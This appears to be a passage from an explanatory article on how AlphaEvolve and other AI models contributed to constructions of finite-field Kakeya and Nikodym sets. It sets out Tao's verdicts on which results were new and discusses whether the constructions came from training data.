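In higher dimensions, Hunter and colleagues replace squares by higher powers. For prime q they can delete at least a constant times q^(d−δ) points, where δ depends only on d and tends to zero as d grows. Their method does not improve on Tao's theorem when q is a high power of a small prime. The construction needs enough integers between 0 and p, and the general bound for q = p^t reduces the exponent by 2 · log t / log p. Once t reaches √p, this reduction is at least 1, and the bound is weaker than deleting q^(d−1) points.

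### Later improvements in 2026

Larger sets of integers without square differences give smaller Nikodym sets. Krachun (2026), in *Square-Difference-Free Sets beyond the Three-Quarter Barrier*, raised the exponent for the size of such integer sets from 0.7334 to about 0.7528 by combining digit restrictions for ten different primes in a new way. For prime q, one can now delete about q^2.2528 points from three-dimensional space and still have a Nikodym set. AlphaEvolve had worked on the same integer problem but only recovered the old construction with modulus 205, and Krachun's improvement required a different kind of construction.

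*A power saving for square-difference-free sets*, an OpenAI preprint with an accompanying Lean formalization, bounds the size of such sets by about N^(1−c) for some fixed c > 0. Ruzsa (2026) cites it in *On the van der Corput property for cubes*. The integer version of the matching method therefore cannot reach q^(3/2), the largest order of magnitude possible for a planar matching.

In *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem*, Pohoata (2026) avoided this limit for many primes by using larger number systems. A small example is the system of numbers a + b√2, where a and b are integers. The square of such a number is (a² + 2b²) + 2ab√2, and its integer part a² + 2b² is positive unless the number is 0. The difference between two multiples of the form b√2 has integer part 0, so it is never a nonzero square. These multiples fill one of the system's two dimensions. In a suitable system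 with n dimensions, the corresponding set fills n − 1 of them, so the loss matters less as n grows.

To return to finite fields, Pohoata fixes a prime r ≥ 5 and considers primes q that leave remainder 1 or r − 1 when divided by r. For large q of this kind, there is a planar matching of size at least a constant times q^(3/2 − 2/(r−1)). Taking r = 11 covers about one prime in five and gives the exponent 1.3, while r = 101 covers about one prime in fifty and gives 1.48. The result disproved a conjecture by Pohoata, Hunter and colleagues that matchings over large prime fields are always smaller than q^(3/2) by a factor of a fixed power of q.

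AI played a larger part in this proof than in Tao's. Pohoata had planned to use larger number systems to reach a weaker exponent in a related problem about points and lines in the ordinary plane. He credits the decisive idea, the set that loses only one dimension, entirely to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. He leaves applications to Nikodym sets to a separate paper. But adding a dimension to the matching gives three-dimensional Nikodym sets with about q^(5/2−ε) points missing, for any fixed ε > 0 and a positive proportion of primes. The missing points are a vanishing share of the q³ points in the space, so the result is compatible with the conjecture that every Nikodym set fills almost all of it.

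## Which of the results were new?

Tao assessed the results in his blog post of 5 November 2025, in replies to readers' comments and in the papers. His verdicts range from a plain rediscovery to "genuinely new". Twice, a construction that had looked new was already in the literature.

| Result | Best known before | What AlphaEvolve found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakeya, d = 2 | p²/2 + p − 1/2, the minimum | The same set | Rediscovery |
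| Kakeya, d = 3 | p³/4 + 7p²/8 + O(p) | p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 | New, by a term of order p |
| Kakeya, d = 4 | p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + O(p²) | p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2)) | Essentially known, with a sharper error term |
| Kakeya, d = 5 | p⁵/16 + 47p⁴/128 + O(p³) | p⁵/16 + 47p⁴/128 + 177p³/256 + O(p^(5/2)) | Same leading terms, with a sharper error term |
| Nikodym, d = 2, q a square | q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) | The same size, after a hint | Special case of a known construction |
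| Nikodym, d = 3, q prime | Nothing non-trivial | About q³ − 8q², numerically | New, but weaker than random deletion for large q |

### Kakeya sets in four and five dimensions

For a while, the four-dimensional result looked like the larger advance. For primes p that leave remainder 1 after division by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set in F_p⁴ with

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2))

points. The lower bound already fixed the leading term, so a substantial gain could only come from the p³ term. An older construction, which Saraf and Sudan published in 2008, has about 5p³/4 there. It has the familiar main part, in which every yᵢ + z² is a square, but covers the missing horizontal directions with an entire horizontal slice. Compared with that set, AlphaEvolve's p³ term is less than half as large.

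The researchers then found that Bukh and Chao had already made this saving by putting a smaller Kakeya set into the slice instead of filling it. Bukh and Chao's formula for d = 4 begins with the same two terms, p⁴/8 + 19p³/32. Georgiev and colleagues report that, after a change of variables, the two sets are identical outside a three-dimensional subspace and fairly similar inside it.

The remaining new results were a more precise count and perhaps a slightly smaller set. Bukh and Chao gave the size only up to an error of O(p²), since they were not concerned with the lower-order terms. Carrying their average over random shifts one step further gives a p² term of 67p²/64, compared with AlphaEvolve's 44p²/64. For p = 101, the difference is about 3,700 points in a set of 13.6 million, ignoring the remaining error terms. But 67/64 is only an average, and a well-chosen shift of the older set might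 be as small as AlphaEvolve's, so Georgiev and colleagues say only that there "may" be a modest improvement.

The first two terms for the five-dimensional set also agree with Bukh and Chao's. Its p³ coefficient is about 0.69, compared with about 0.90 for the average over random shifts.

### Why people had to check these proofs

The exact formula in three dimensions was possible because the equation w² = u² + 1 has p − 1 solutions for every odd prime p. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof led to elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ − x. The number of solutions of such an equation is close to p but varies irregularly. For example, y² = x³ − x has 7 solutions when p is 5 or 13, 15 when p is 17, and 39 when p is 29. Helmut Hasse proved that the number differs from p by at most 2√p, but no polynomial in p gives it exactly. If errors of order √p arise for about p curves,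 they can add up to order p^(3/2), which is the size of the error term in the four-dimensional formula. Tao thinks an exact expression for this error term is unlikely to exist.

This ruled out checking the formula against recorded sizes, which had worked in three dimensions. For p = 101, p^(3/2) is about 1,015, and the O-notation allows any constant multiple of that, so a mismatch of a few thousand points would not have exposed a mistake. Counts for many large primes could have made the coefficient 11/16 more believable, but could not have confirmed the formula as an exact match does. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues checked it by hand, and did the same in five dimensions.

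### Planar Nikodym sets and a hint

When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew of planar Nikodym sets that miss about q^(3/2) points, close to the maximum possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that miss on the order of q log q points. For q = 101² = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000, while q log q is about 94,000.

The researchers repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that a set of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) was possible, without telling it how to build one. It immediately found sets missing c · q^(3/2) points for a small constant c > 0, and eventually found several constructions of the stated size. In another experiment, they gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper with a complicated construction and asked it to reproduce the construction in code. It did so after a few hundred iterations, and its version was slightly better than the original for small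 primes.

It is unclear why the size alone helped so much. The exponent may have been a clue, because a set of q^(3/2) points can consist of √q curves with q points each, and when q is a square, F_q contains a smaller field with √q elements. The hint may also have worked partly as encouragement. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that phrases like "You can do this" seemed to improve AlphaEvolve's results, though the team does not understand why.

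One of the constructions does use √q curves. Let r = √q, and let c be an element of F_r with no square root in F_r. Every element of F_q then has the form a + b√c with a and b in F_r, and a is its real part, by analogy with complex numbers. AlphaEvolve deleted parabolas y − x² = s, eventually using three quarters of the values s with real part 0. Deep Think analysed this construction, adjusted its parameters and obtained a set of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q^(5/4) log q).

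Tao improved the error term by deleting all r of these parabolas, which together have q^(3/2) points, and restoring some points at random. For q = 25, the parabolas contain 125 points, and a planar Nikodym set can omit at most 126.

Tao's argument requires −1 to be a square in F_r. Take a deleted point (x₀, y₀) and the tangent to its parabola, which consists of the points (x₀ + t, y₀ + 2x₀t). Along this line,

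y − x² = (y₀ − x₀²) − t².

The bracket has real part 0. If t = a + b√c, the real part of t² is a² + cb², which is zero only when t = 0, so the tangent contains no other deleted point. Each remaining point lies on r + 1 lines with exactly one deleted point. Tao restores each deleted point with probability C · log q / √q, for some constant C > 2. For large q, this very likely leaves every remaining point on at least one line with no deleted points, and it restores only O(q log q) points.

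Tao's paper introduces this as a new construction that matches the known bound, but the revised version of 30 November 2025 identifies it as a special case of an existing construction based on unitals. A unital is a set of r³ + 1 points in the projective plane over F_q that every line meets in either 1 or r + 1 points. The projective plane is the ordinary plane with a point at infinity added for each direction and a line through these new points. Work by Baker and Ebert in 1992 implies that adding one point at infinity to the r³ points of the parabolas gives a unital. In 2015, Blokhuis, Brouwer and colleagues had used random changes to build sets of the same kind as Tao's from arbitrary unitals. Tao thanks the mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer for the references on unitals.

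### Training data or independent discovery?

The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the paper by Bukh and Chao, and at first they did not know about it. In the blog post, Tao suggested that AlphaEvolve might have absorbed the construction from its training data. Replying to a reader the next day, he listed three possibilities: AlphaEvolve used the paper directly, found the construction independently, or started with ideas from similar literature and optimized them into almost the same set. He said it was still unclear which was right.

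The paper had been public since 2021, so it may well have been in the language model's training data. AlphaEvolve also proposed known answers very quickly on other problems. When the best function was a Gaussian (a bell curve), it often proposed one in an early round, and the researchers had to disguise the problem considerably before it produced anything else.

But the exact match outside the three-dimensional subspace is little evidence that AlphaEvolve relied on this particular paper, because Bukh and Chao's set there is the older one, which Dvir devised and Saraf and Sudan published. Bukh and Chao added the saving inside the subspace, which is the kind of saving that AlphaEvolve's scoring rewards. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve also positioned the smaller set better than their random shifts do on average. A search that started from the older construction could have made both improvements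 without the 2021 paper, so the third of Tao's possibilities is the most plausible.

AlphaEvolve does not automatically reproduce published constructions, as the planar Nikodym runs show. Sets missing q^(3/2) points had been in the literature for a decade, yet the first run fell far short of them. The second run, which included a hint, succeeded quickly. The hint may have helped the model recall something it had seen, or it may only have given the search a better target. A language model trained only on texts from before 2021 would be a cleaner test for the Kakeya construction, but models that old were much worse at writing programs.

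Tao is "quite confident" that results better than any in the literature did not come from training data. Their ingredients can still be old, as they are in the three-dimensional Kakeya set.

### The three-dimensional Nikodym sets

Tao called only AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Nikodym sets "genuinely new". For prime q, AlphaEvolve had no earlier non-trivial construction to copy. The problem was also hard enough for the choice of language model to matter. On a simpler problem, a model costing about one fifteenth as much per input token was the cheapest way to beat the published record, but it did not find the most elaborate Nikodym constructions.

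However, a construction did not have to be strong to be first. Random deletion has a proof of about a page and removes more points than AlphaEvolve's surfaces once q is large. Tao wrote that it was, in retrospect, an obvious thing to try. Most earlier work had tried to prove that Nikodym sets must be large, so easy ways to make them smaller had received little attention. AlphaEvolve's surfaces were useful mainly as "a great jumping-off point for human intuition", as Georgiev and colleagues put it.

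### A new construction for an old theorem

Google DeepMind's vice president of science gives a much shorter account in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), writing that the work with Tao and Gómez-Serrano included "discovering a new construction for the finite-field Kakeya conjecture".

AlphaEvolve found a new construction, but Dvir had already proved the finite field Kakeya conjecture in 2008. As Dhar and Dvir explain, the conjecture concerned lower bounds on the size of Kakeya sets, so a small Kakeya set could not have helped to prove it. A sequence of sufficiently small sets could have disproved it, but Dvir's theorem rules that out. AlphaEvolve's sets concern the exact minimum size, which is still unknown in three or more dimensions. Kohli's wording could lead a reader to think that AlphaEvolve had made progress on an open conjecture. Georgiev and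 colleagues avoid this confusion by referring to the finite field Kakeya "problem".

### What an expert could have found

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that people have missed because the right combination of standard ideas takes too long to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a genuinely new insight. The Kakeya sets fit the first description well, since their main ingredients were already in the literature. The researchers accept that ordinary numerical experiments might have led to the four-dimensional set, but they expect this would have taken a long time.

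Gómez-Serrano made a similar point to Quanta Magazine in 2026. He said that an expert working for a few months might have obtained any one of the team's results, but that the team reached comparable results in "a day or two" without being experts in many of the fields. Across the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

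The comparison with non-experts fits the work on Kakeya sets less well. Tao helped strengthen Dvir's theorem in 2008, and the hint in the planar Nikodym experiment came from knowledge of the literature. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. The day or two also excludes the later work on Tao's Nikodym theorem.

Tao told Quanta Magazine that current AI models are very good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit", but that their successes are scattered among many unreported failures. To make AlphaEvolve's failures visible, he and his coauthors reported every problem they attempted with it, including those they tried only briefly.
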